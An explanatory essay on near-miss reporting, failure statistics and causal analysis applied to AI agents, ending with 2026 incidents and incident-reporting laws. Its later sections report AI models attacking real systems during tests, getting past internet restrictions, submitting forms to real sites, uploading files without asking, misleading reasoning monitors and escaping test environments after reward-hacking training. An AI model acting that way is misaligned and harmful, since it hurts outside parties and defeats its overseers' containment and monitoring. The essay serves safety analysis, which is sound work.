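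A single report can be enough to remove a hazard, even if it doesn't show how often the hazard causes mistakes. After one alert from NASA, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge the painted "X" on a closed piece of pavement and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for a taxiway.

The FAA warns that people should not generally use ASRS reports "to determine distributions or trends". Reporting is voluntary, and some people report mainly to protect themselves. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the agency does not verify the reports. The number of reports fell by 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall does not show that flying became 39 per cent safer. Still, the FAA thinks the reports may be very effective for finding hazards and the precursors of accidents.

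This limit comes from voluntary reporting and does not apply to every record of near misses. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported. Anyone who trusts that figure can estimate the total number of collisions from the number reported. The hotel's supplier can count events directly, because its software can automatically log every refused deletion and every run.

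### Do near misses have the same causes as accidents?

Near misses are a good guide to preventing accidents only if the two have similar causes. H. W. Heinrich, who worked in insurance, popularised the assumption that they do in his book *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. He also sorted 50,000 accidents by cause and reported that the main causes were the same at every level of severity. However, Wright (2002) points out in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* that Heinrich gave each accident only one cause, apparently chose all the causes himself and did not test whether anyone else would choose the same ones.

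A ratio between two kinds of event does not show that they share a cause. Many safety managers nevertheless took Heinrich's ratio as proof that reducing minor accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion. A town may have 300 parking offences for every burglary, but reducing parking offences would not reduce burglaries. The ratios also vary widely. Frank Bird, who analysed about 1.75 million reports from 297 companies, found 600 incidents without visible damage for every serious injury, and another researcher estimated 70,000 near accidents for every death.

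The 1980 edition of Heinrich's own book, revised with two co-authors, rejects the assumption. It reports that handling materials accounted for 25 per cent of temporary disabilities but only 6 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13 per cent of the deaths and permanent total disabilities but hardly any lesser injuries. Wright replies that this confuses how often accidents happen with why they happen. She has a point, because "electricity" is a type of accident, and poor training might cause both an electrocution and a strained back. But a company that tried to prevent deaths by studying its most common injuries would still give too little attention to electrical hazards.

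The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows that a good record on injuries such as falls and cut hands is not evidence that a crew can control a well. In April 2010, company executives were visiting the drilling rig, partly to mark seven years without an injury that had cost anyone a day's work. During their visit, the well blew out and 11 people died.

Wright tested the assumption on 240 incidents at one British railway company. Of these, 17 had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused damage and 198 were near misses. She assigned 750 causes in all, using a list of 21 that ranged from inattention to staffing, and compared each cause's share of the total at each level of severity. Only three of the 21 differed significantly: training, procedures, and mistakes in working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. She called this "qualified support" for the assumption. *Predicting the causes of SPAD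 incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses on Dutch railways.

The British result of "18 out of 21" is weaker than it looks, because a test on so few serious accidents can easily miss a real difference. Injuries contributed only 78 of the 750 causes. If some cause had made up 8 of those 78, twice its share of the causes of near misses, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Technical faults made up about 5 per cent of the causes of injuries and 14 per cent of the causes of near misses. That difference would have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but not at the stricter level that Wright used because she was making several comparisons.

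Wright acknowledges that the incidents also came from different kinds of investigation. Formal inquiries examined the most serious accidents in depth, while some near misses were known only from one employee's confidential account. Injuries had an average of 4.6 recorded causes and near misses 2.9, perhaps only because investigators had examined the injuries more closely. This could also explain the difference in training, since investigators are more likely than a driver to ask how the company trained its staff.

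A near miss must also differ from an accident in at least one way, because something stopped it from becoming one. ASRS analysts record these "recovery" factors for every incident they code. Recovery can make near misses a poor guide to which errors to fix first, even when both begin with the same errors, as these invented figures for a hotel agent show.

| Error | Times it happens | Share that someone catches | Near misses | Accidents |
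|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message addressed to the wrong guest | 900 | 99% | 891 | 9 |
| Wrong bookings deleted | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |

Misaddressed messages make up 95 per cent of the near misses, but wrong deletions make up 85 per cent of the accidents. A manager who ranked the problems by near misses would mistakenly tackle misaddressed messages first. The log still shows that both errors happen. If it also records how often someone catches each error, the manager can tell which is more dangerous.

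### Calculating how close an event came to disaster

Nuclear disasters are too rare for engineers to learn much from counting them, so they calculate how close lesser events came to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks events at power stations by the probability that they would have led to reactor core damage. A fault that left equipment unavailable counts as a precursor if it raised that probability by at least one in a million.

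The calculation uses a model of the plant. Suppose a station loses outside power once in 50 years on average. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and its remaining safety measures fail one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the expected rate of core damage is

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 8 in 100 million per year.

If one generator is broken, engineers replace its 1/50 with 1, and the rate rises to 4 in a million per year. Three months with the broken generator would add about one in a million to the probability of core damage, even if the outside power never failed. A real plant model contains far more equipment and many more sequences of failures. In October 2024, operators at the South Texas Project could not open a relief valve from the control room. According to the NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025), the fault raised the probability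 of core damage by three in a million.

This is a forward process in Taleb's sense, because engineers start from the plant's design and work out what could happen. Its weakness is that the answer depends on the model they use. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators. Multiplying the generators' separate chances of failure, as if the failures were independent, would have made this seem almost impossible.

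No comparable model seems to exist for general-purpose AI agents. A generator has a known job, and records from many similar generators show how often they fail to start, but an agent may do thousands of different jobs, and its failure rate on one may be a poor guide to its rate on another. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an agent can fail. A company can more easily model the ordinary safeguards around it. Suppose that hotel staff approve one in ten wrong deletions and that the backup fails one time in 20. If these failures are independent, a wrong deletion that staff refused had a 1 in 200 chance of becoming a permanent loss. At a hotel without a backup, the same event would have had a 1 in 10 chance and would deserve attention sooner.

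This method suits self-driving cars better because their main dangers are physical. When a robotaxi stops just short of oncoming traffic, its maker can simulate the event repeatedly with slightly different speeds and distances, and count how often the cars collide. The count would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers react.

### What near-miss collection exists for AI

AI has no widely adopted system like ASRS, but AI companies already collect much of the raw material for one. Sidhu and colleagues describe how some providers use automatic filters to check a model's inputs and outputs, send suspicious exchanges to slower and more thorough checks, and periodically search stored logs for problems the filters missed. A blocked answer may be a near miss or a false alarm, and staff have to sort through a great many alerts. Without a common way to classify near misses, outsiders could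 not compare them across companies even if the companies published them.

Anyone who designs a near-miss system for AI will also have to choose whether it is for learning from mistakes or punishing them. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems did both successfully, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to a body that may fine them. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. For AI, such groups might include the developer's engineers, the companies that deploy an agent and the employees who approve its actions, since each sees failures that the others miss.

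### When a near miss makes people take more risk

Collecting near misses will not help if people treat them as proof that the system is safe. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who learned of a near miss were more likely to choose a risky option than people who did not. In one experiment, participants had to decide whether a Mars rover should drive on when a dust storm might damage it. Everyone received the same odds, but those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. They seem to have accepted the odds but felt less worried. Something similar may have happened at NASA, where foam had broken off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

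Survival can be a good reason to feel safer when nobody knows the odds of failure. If a bridge carries a heavy lorry without cracking, the next driver has more reason to trust it. But a near miss is evidence of danger as well as safety. When a hotel employee refuses a wrong deletion, the manager learns that the agent attempts such deletions and that the employee caught this one. The catch is weak evidence that the employee is reliable, because someone who catches 99 per cent of wrong deletions is only about twice as likely to have caught this one as someone who catches half.

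A report's wording can also change how people react to a near miss. In later experiments, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious when the description stressed how close the event came to causing damage. "The confirmation step worked as intended" and "one click prevented the loss of a year's bookings" could describe the same event. A useful report would include what stopped the deletion and how often that safeguard works.

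### What 300,000 runs without failure can show

Suppose the supplier's agent has completed 300,000 runs without a single failure. If every run has the same probability p of failing, and one run's failure does not affect another's, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the record, we can set this probability to 5 per cent:

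(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300,000 runs without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure in that many runs would be more than 95 per cent.

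The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true failure rate might be one in a billion. It also does not show why nothing went wrong. The limit is the same whether the model is reliable, the confirmation step stops its mistakes, or customers give the agent only easy work. A supplier that removed the confirmation step because the agent had a perfect record might then see failures that the step had been preventing.

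Even under ideal conditions, the rule requires a lot of data for rare failures. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they killed people no more often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars have now driven almost that far in total, but they have used many versions of the software, so each version has a shorter record.

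Each row of the table shows how much the limit for the supplier's agent weakens when just one of the rule's assumptions fails.

| Situation | What the record amounts to | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 300,000 runs | 1 in 100,000 runs |
| People would notice only half of all failures | 150,000 runs | 1 in 50,000 runs |
| The supplier changed the model after 290,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 1 in about 3,300 runs |
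| Customers start using it for a job that made up 1 in 1,000 past runs | 300 runs | 1 in 100 runs of that job |
| Whatever causes a failure affects every copy on the same day, and there are 1,000 runs a day | 300 days | 1 in 100 days |

The last row matters especially for AI. A thousand copies of an agent share the same model and often the same instructions, so they can make the same mistake at once, whereas a thousand clerks make most of their mistakes separately. If a booking website changes its date format and the model misreads the new one, every copy may delete the wrong bookings that morning. The supplier's 300,000 runs then amount to 300 days' experience of such changes, and a single bad day could bring a thousand failures. In practice the copies may handle different tasks and respond somewhat differently, so the runs are usually equivalent to somewhere between 300 and 300,000 independent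 trials.

People may also notice a company's record only because it contains no failures. If the failure rate were 1 in 100,000, about one company in 20 would complete 300,000 runs without a failure. Among 20 companies that each completed that many runs, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one had no failures, and the agent's salespeople would probably cite that company's record.

The size of the possible loss matters too. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 costs an average of one cent per run if each failure costs $1,000, but $1,000 per run if each costs $100 million. A record with no failures fits both cases equally well. Taleb's *Glossary* uses "Extremistan" for the setting in which a single observation can dominate the total. It also describes a circular problem, in which people need to know how losses are distributed to judge whether they have enough data, but need the data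 to find out how losses are distributed. The supplier can partly avoid this problem by limiting what the agent can do. If the agent cannot spend more than $500 without approval, and that limit works, the supplier can rule out an unapproved $100 million purchase without data on past losses.

### Taleb's turkey and the problem of survival

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb adapts Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken into one about a turkey. A farmer feeds the turkey every day for 1,000 days, and each feeding makes it more confident that people will look after it. The farmer kills it shortly before Thanksgiving, when its confidence is highest.

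After 1,000 days of feeding, a turkey that knew the rule of three would have calculated that its daily risk of being killed was below 3 in 1,000. The arithmetic would have been correct, but the risk was not constant, because the farmer was feeding the turkey in order to kill it. Taleb notes that the killing surprises the turkey but not the butcher. The turkey might have learned of the plan from the farmer's schedule, but not from more days of feeding.

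An AI agent's record is like the turkey's when its good behaviour depends on something that is about to change. For example, an agent may have deleted nothing for a year because it had permission only to read files. Its record would then be almost no evidence of how it will behave once somebody lets it delete them. The same would be true of a model that behaved well only because it detected that people were watching. A customer who sees only a record without failures could miss either danger, but the developer could test for the first by giving the agent permission to delete files in a copy, and for the second by making it look as if nobody is watching.

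Ordinary statistics are enough for many other AI systems. If an unchanged model reads invoices all year, staff check a random sample, and no single mistake can cost more than the invoice, the rule of three gives a useful upper limit on the error rate. Taleb's *Glossary* warns against the "round-trip fallacy", confusing an absence of evidence with evidence of absence. A long search that would probably have found mistakes is still evidence that they are uncommon, but it would be a fallacy to conclude that they never happen, or that a much worse kind cannot happen.

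A record can also mislead when the people studying it could not have survived the event they are looking for. Taleb asks why the bubonic plague didn't kill more people. People offer theories about the disease, but if it had killed everybody, nobody would be here to ask. He therefore advises against immediately looking for causes when our own survival was at stake. By the same reasoning, people who would not have survived a nuclear war cannot tell from its absence whether deterrence, diplomacy or luck prevented it.

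Survival may still be evidence of something. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and is still alive after they all fire. He could never have observed his own death, but he can reasonably suspect that they meant to miss. He cannot tell from his survival alone whether they acted on orders, out of pity or for a bribe. So Taleb's argument is strong against claims to know why a disaster did not happen, but weaker against the claim that its absence is a little reassuring.

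Near misses can help with this problem because people survive to study them. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the warning was a false alarm. Historians can find out what made the system fail and why Petrov doubted the warning, which they could not learn from the absence of war alone.

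Most AI failures do not raise the problem of survival, since a hotel that loses its bookings can still report the loss. A supplier faces a milder version of the problem if it surveys only its current customers and misses those that its agent put out of business. The full problem arises only with an AI disaster that would leave few or no people to record it. Developers could not tell from decades without such a disaster which precaution had worked, or whether any had. To find out, they would have to examine the occasions when a model got past some of its safeguards and work out what stopped it.

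## Deciding what to do before the cause is established

Working out how and why a model got past its safeguards can take months. In the meantime, the developer has to decide whether to keep running it, and can do so without knowing the cause. If a hotel stops its agent from deleting anything, the agent won't wrongly delete any more bookings, whether the problem came from the model, the manager's wording or a missing confirmation step. But the agent also won't make the deletions the hotel wants. Knowing the cause would mainly let the hotel choose a narrower, less disruptive measure.

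### What a wrong cause costs, and what waiting costs

A company that acts on a false cause may waste money on a useless fix or introduce a harmful one. It may also stop looking for the real fault because it believes it has solved the problem.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. If that were the whole explanation, making it clearer to the model that the systems were real would have been an easy fix.

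In a fuller assessment on 9 September, Anthropic tested that idea on the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers reran the model from points in the original transcript and gave it clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also tried out new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The monitors missed this incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

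The main risk of waiting to establish the cause is that the failure may happen again. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that uploaded material to public file-hosting services without asking the user, once in October and once in January. Blocking such uploads after the first incident would probably have prevented the second, even if nobody knew why the model had done it. But a company can act early only if it notices the first failure, and OpenAI may not have noticed the October upload in time.

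### A cheap safeguard and an expensive one

A hypothetical example shows how a company can compare these costs. Wrong deletions cost the hotel supplier's customers $30,000 a month. An engineer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they happen because the agent mixes up records when one employee manages several hotels.

The supplier could limit each session to one hotel's records. This would cost $1,500 a month in staff time, and the supplier could switch the limit off at any time. Or it could rebuild its system with a separate database for each hotel, at an unrecoverable cost of $360,000. If she is right, the limit would prevent half of the losses and the rebuild would prevent all of them, but neither would prevent any if she is wrong. The supplier expects to replace the agent in two years.

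Let q be the probability that she is right. If a measure costs C and saves B when she is right, it saves more than it costs on average when q × B > C, or q > C / B.

| Measure (constructed figures) | Cost over two years | Saving if she is right | Pays if the probability is above | Expected result at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hotel per session | $36,000 | $360,000 | 10% | Gain of $36,000 |
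| Separate databases | $360,000 | $720,000 | 50% | Loss of $216,000 |

The supplier should introduce the session limit rather than rebuild the system. It doesn't need an exact probability, because any figure between 10 and 50 per cent leads to the same decision. Above 50 per cent, the rebuild is better than doing nothing, but it is better than the session limit only above 90 per cent.

The limit is worth still more because the supplier can reverse it. If the supplier can tell after two months whether the limit works, and drops it if it doesn't, being wrong will cost $3,000 instead of $36,000. The expected gain then rises from $36,000 to $62,400.

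These results depend heavily on the size of the losses. If wrong deletions cost ten times as much, the rebuild would be worth its cost at any probability above 5 per cent. A company that a loss could ruin may therefore be right to make an expensive, permanent change on weak evidence. In *The Black Swan*, Taleb similarly advises people to base decisions more on consequences, which they can know, than on probabilities, which they can't.

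Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a simple measure. The company asked outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". Anthropic believed that the second phrasing, which was false, had contributed to the July incidents. If that is wrong, the testers have still lost almost nothing by changing a sentence.

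### Two broad precautions from 2026

AI companies took much broader measures that autumn. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described actions that Claude had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

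Anthropic grouped the cases by what Claude did, such as submitting a sensitive form when it should not have, and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. These groups describe Claude's behaviour without explaining it. For the more serious July incidents, the company had proposed two causes: recklessness, and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The suspension of live web access in evaluations doesn't depend on knowing the cause, because a model without that access can't submit a form to a real agency. But it makes evaluations less like real use, and it doesn't cover Claude's ordinary use inside the company, where some of the unintended actions took place.

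OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, as described in its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run had got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

Four days before the pause began, Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, talked with Fried and Sabin about the causes of earlier incidents. Chen blamed a combination of inadequate security controls and models whose abilities had grown faster than the company expected. OpenAI did not have to decide which mattered more before pausing, because stopping a training run keeps it from failing again for either reason.

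However, a pause only postpones the problem unless something changes before work resumes. On 23 October, OpenAI said that it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This measure can work even if no one knows why models misbehave, as long as the barriers hold. In July, OpenAI models had escaped the controls on an evaluation and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI therefore had reason to test the new barriers, and it used its strongest models to attack them, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

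A company can also decide in advance what will make it pause development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes an earlier pause, which OpenAI announced in August. The company had judged that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy committed it to pausing development at that level. It said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Under such a policy, a model's measured abilities are enough to justify a pause, even if nobody has explained a failure.

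In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The developer would have to give evidence that the run was safe enough to continue, so critics would not need to show why it was dangerous.

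### What the law requires about causes, and how soon

An AI incident raises two causal questions: whether the system caused the harm, and why it behaved as it did. The reporting laws require an early answer mainly to the first.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They can't postpone the report until they are sure, because the final deadline runs from when they learn of the incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other cases. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025.

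The Act places a separate duty on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet it. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the developers of such models.

| Rule | First report due | What it requires about causes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 to 15 days | A likely link between system and harm, then an investigation | Start date depends on the system |
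| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days | A root cause analysis by the final report | The duty behind it has applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Same definition of an incident as California's | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

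Article 73 has the most complicated status. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delays to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. A provider therefore has to check which date now applies to its product.

SB 53 requires a short, plain statement of what happened and the reasons it counts as a critical safety incident. For three of the four kinds of incident, these reasons include a causal claim, for example that a loss of control over a model caused a death. But a developer can establish this claim without knowing what in the model's training led to the loss of control. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, need not have harmed anyone.

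Article 73 also requires providers to tell the authorities before they investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Switching the agent off and saving a copy would usually let providers act quickly and still follow this rule, because it stops the harm and keeps the evidence.

### Whether early reports lead to premature causes

Anthropic's July report shows that early explanations can be wrong even when the company has the logs. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It explained that the first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly. By then, the first explanation had stood for 41 days, long enough for journalists to repeat it and for someone to enter it in a database as the cause.

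The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and the agent missed some that showed internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident among the missed transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. Waiting for that larger search would have made the July report more accurate but delayed disclosure of the first three incidents.

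The mistake was therefore to state a cause confidently in a report that only needed to describe the events. This is more likely when the deadline is short and the form has a box for "root cause" but no option for "not yet known". A company that wants to reassure people can make the same mistake without any deadline.

Staged reports reduce the problem by separating description from explanation. Fried and Sabin describe the procedure OpenAI adopted in September. The company publishes simple cases within six business days and cases needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, take longer, but OpenAI may issue a first notice before the investigation ends. Under the EU's code of practice, companies update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Article 73 also lets a provider send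 an incomplete report and complete it later.

A correction helps only if it reaches the people who read the first version. A coder who labelled the July incidents from the first report may never see the September one. Database maintainers should therefore record the date of the report each cause came from, and reopen the entry when the company publishes a new report. Companies could make this easier by stating in the first report which causes they are still investigating and when they expect to say more.

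### The case for analysing incidents, and the case for restraint

McGregor argues that without a shared record of failures, companies repeat one another's mistakes. His argument does not depend on proving a general cause, because another company's failure is useful to a team if it suggests a test the team had not thought of.

Anthropic's response to the July incidents supports him, because the incidents led to a useful test before anyone had settled their cause. Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. After the incidents, it built one as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated,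 so Anthropic is cautious about inferring what they would do in reality.

McGregor also wants companies to treat a first failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason for punishment. He recognises that fear of lawsuits makes this difficult. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. He advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability.

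That advice is practical, but it could leave engineers with requirements and no reasons for them. An engineer who finds the rule "agents must confirm deletions" would not know which failure it was meant to prevent, or whether a new model still needs it. Outsiders would have no causal claim to test. McGregor also advises governments to start with AI security incidents, because governments already have procedures for security data and the politics are easier. Such a collection would probably miss many accidents that involve no attacker, and the InjecAgent test also leaves these out.

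Anthropic's investigation also supports restraint. The company had the transcripts, the models and the training data, but still could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. An analyst with a few news reports is unlikely to do better. Wei and Heim note that public databases often lack the information people need to learn about safety. They also cite normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents in complex systems are inevitable over time. On that view, removing the cause of the last accident will not prevent the next, and companies should put more effort into limiting the damage.

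Anthropic believes that the July incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, and according to Fried and Sabin, many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many such incidents. These are good reasons to put containment first, but looking for causes still matters because barriers sometimes fail, and then the outcome depends on how the model behaves. McGregor's case and the case for restraint conflict less than they seem to, since McGregor's best supports collecting incidents and building tests from them, while the case for restraint is strongest against announcing a cause that nobody has tested.

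### Words for how well a cause is supported

Investigators can avoid many of these problems by stating what kind of evidence they have for each claim. Pittaras and McGregor's labels, "known" and "potential", record how confident a coder is. A label that names the kind of evidence is easier to check, because a reader can ask to see the evidence.

| Grade | Claim about the hotel | Evidence that earns the grade | What would lower it |
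|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | The agent deleted the bookings, and it had no confirmation step | Original logs, saved settings or direct witnesses | Signs that the records are incomplete or that someone changed them |
| Suspected | The agent deleted them because it overlooked the tax note | A plausible way for the factor to cause the failure, and evidence that it was present | Evidence that the factor was absent, or a good replay in which changing it makes no difference |
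| Supported by replay | Monday's deletion would probably not have happened with the confirmation step | Many replays, changed and unchanged, from the same starting point, with a clear difference in the failure rate | A poor reconstruction, too few replays, or a change that also altered something else |
| Supported by comparison | Agents without the step delete the wrong records more often | A randomised trial, or a well-matched comparison that includes ordinary runs | Confounding, unequal reporting of failures, or a change of model |

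"Observed" applies to events and conditions, never to a cause. Neither replay nor comparison is the better grade in every case, because replay supports a claim about one incident and comparison supports a claim about many.

The grades also help a company decide what to do. A suspected cause can justify a session limit that the supplier can quickly switch off. Before paying for new databases, the supplier should normally want a replay or a comparison, unless the possible loss is too large to risk waiting.

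The July incidents show that related claims can get very different grades. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of that transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. These replays support the claim that the lack of such clues contributed to the incident. For Mythos 5, the replays counted against the claim that it would have stopped if given better evidence, short of proof, that the systems were real.

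A third model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the systems as real. In most of Anthropic's reruns, however, it carried on, so a reader who concluded from the transcript that the model could be trusted to stop would have been wrong.

Anthropic suspected that the July incidents were partly due to flawed training tasks, on which a model can earn rewards by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several public Claude models. Anthropic's hypothesis therefore needs two grades. The comparison supports the claim that such training can produce this behaviour, although the experiment involved only one specially trained model. The claim that it caused the July incidents is still only suspected.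 In its September assessment, Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined, which is a reason for caution.
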